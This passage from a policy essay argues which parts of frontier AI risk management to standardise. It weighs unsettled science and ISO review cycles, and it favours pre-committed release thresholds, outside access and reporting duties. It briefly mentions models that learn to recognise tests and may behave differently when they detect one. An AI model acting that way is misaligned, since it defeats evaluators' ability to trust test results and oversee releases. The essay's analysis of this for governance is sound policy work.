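A third group considers the science too unsettled to standardise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* supports this view, reporting a lack of stable scientific consensus. Nobody can yet reliably measure how a model would behave if it didn't detect a test. If a committee standardised a test method now, companies might have a reason to keep using it after models had learned to recognise it, and ISO reviews its standards only about every five years. The Code's chairs wanted a review roughly every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

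Each view fits one of the three types of open problem. Better use of existing standards would help where companies ignore what experts agree on, new standards would help where frontier practice and risk management conflict, and only research can help where scientists disagree. It therefore seems reasonable to standardise what doesn't depend on unsettled science: a rule, signed before testing, for which results would stop a release; access for outsiders; a list of changes that trigger a new assessment; and a duty to report how the tests were done. Test methods and numerical limits belong in guidance that experts can revise within months. The refund agent's developer could then replace its 400 test cases when a better test appears, but would still have to decide before testing which result would stop the release.
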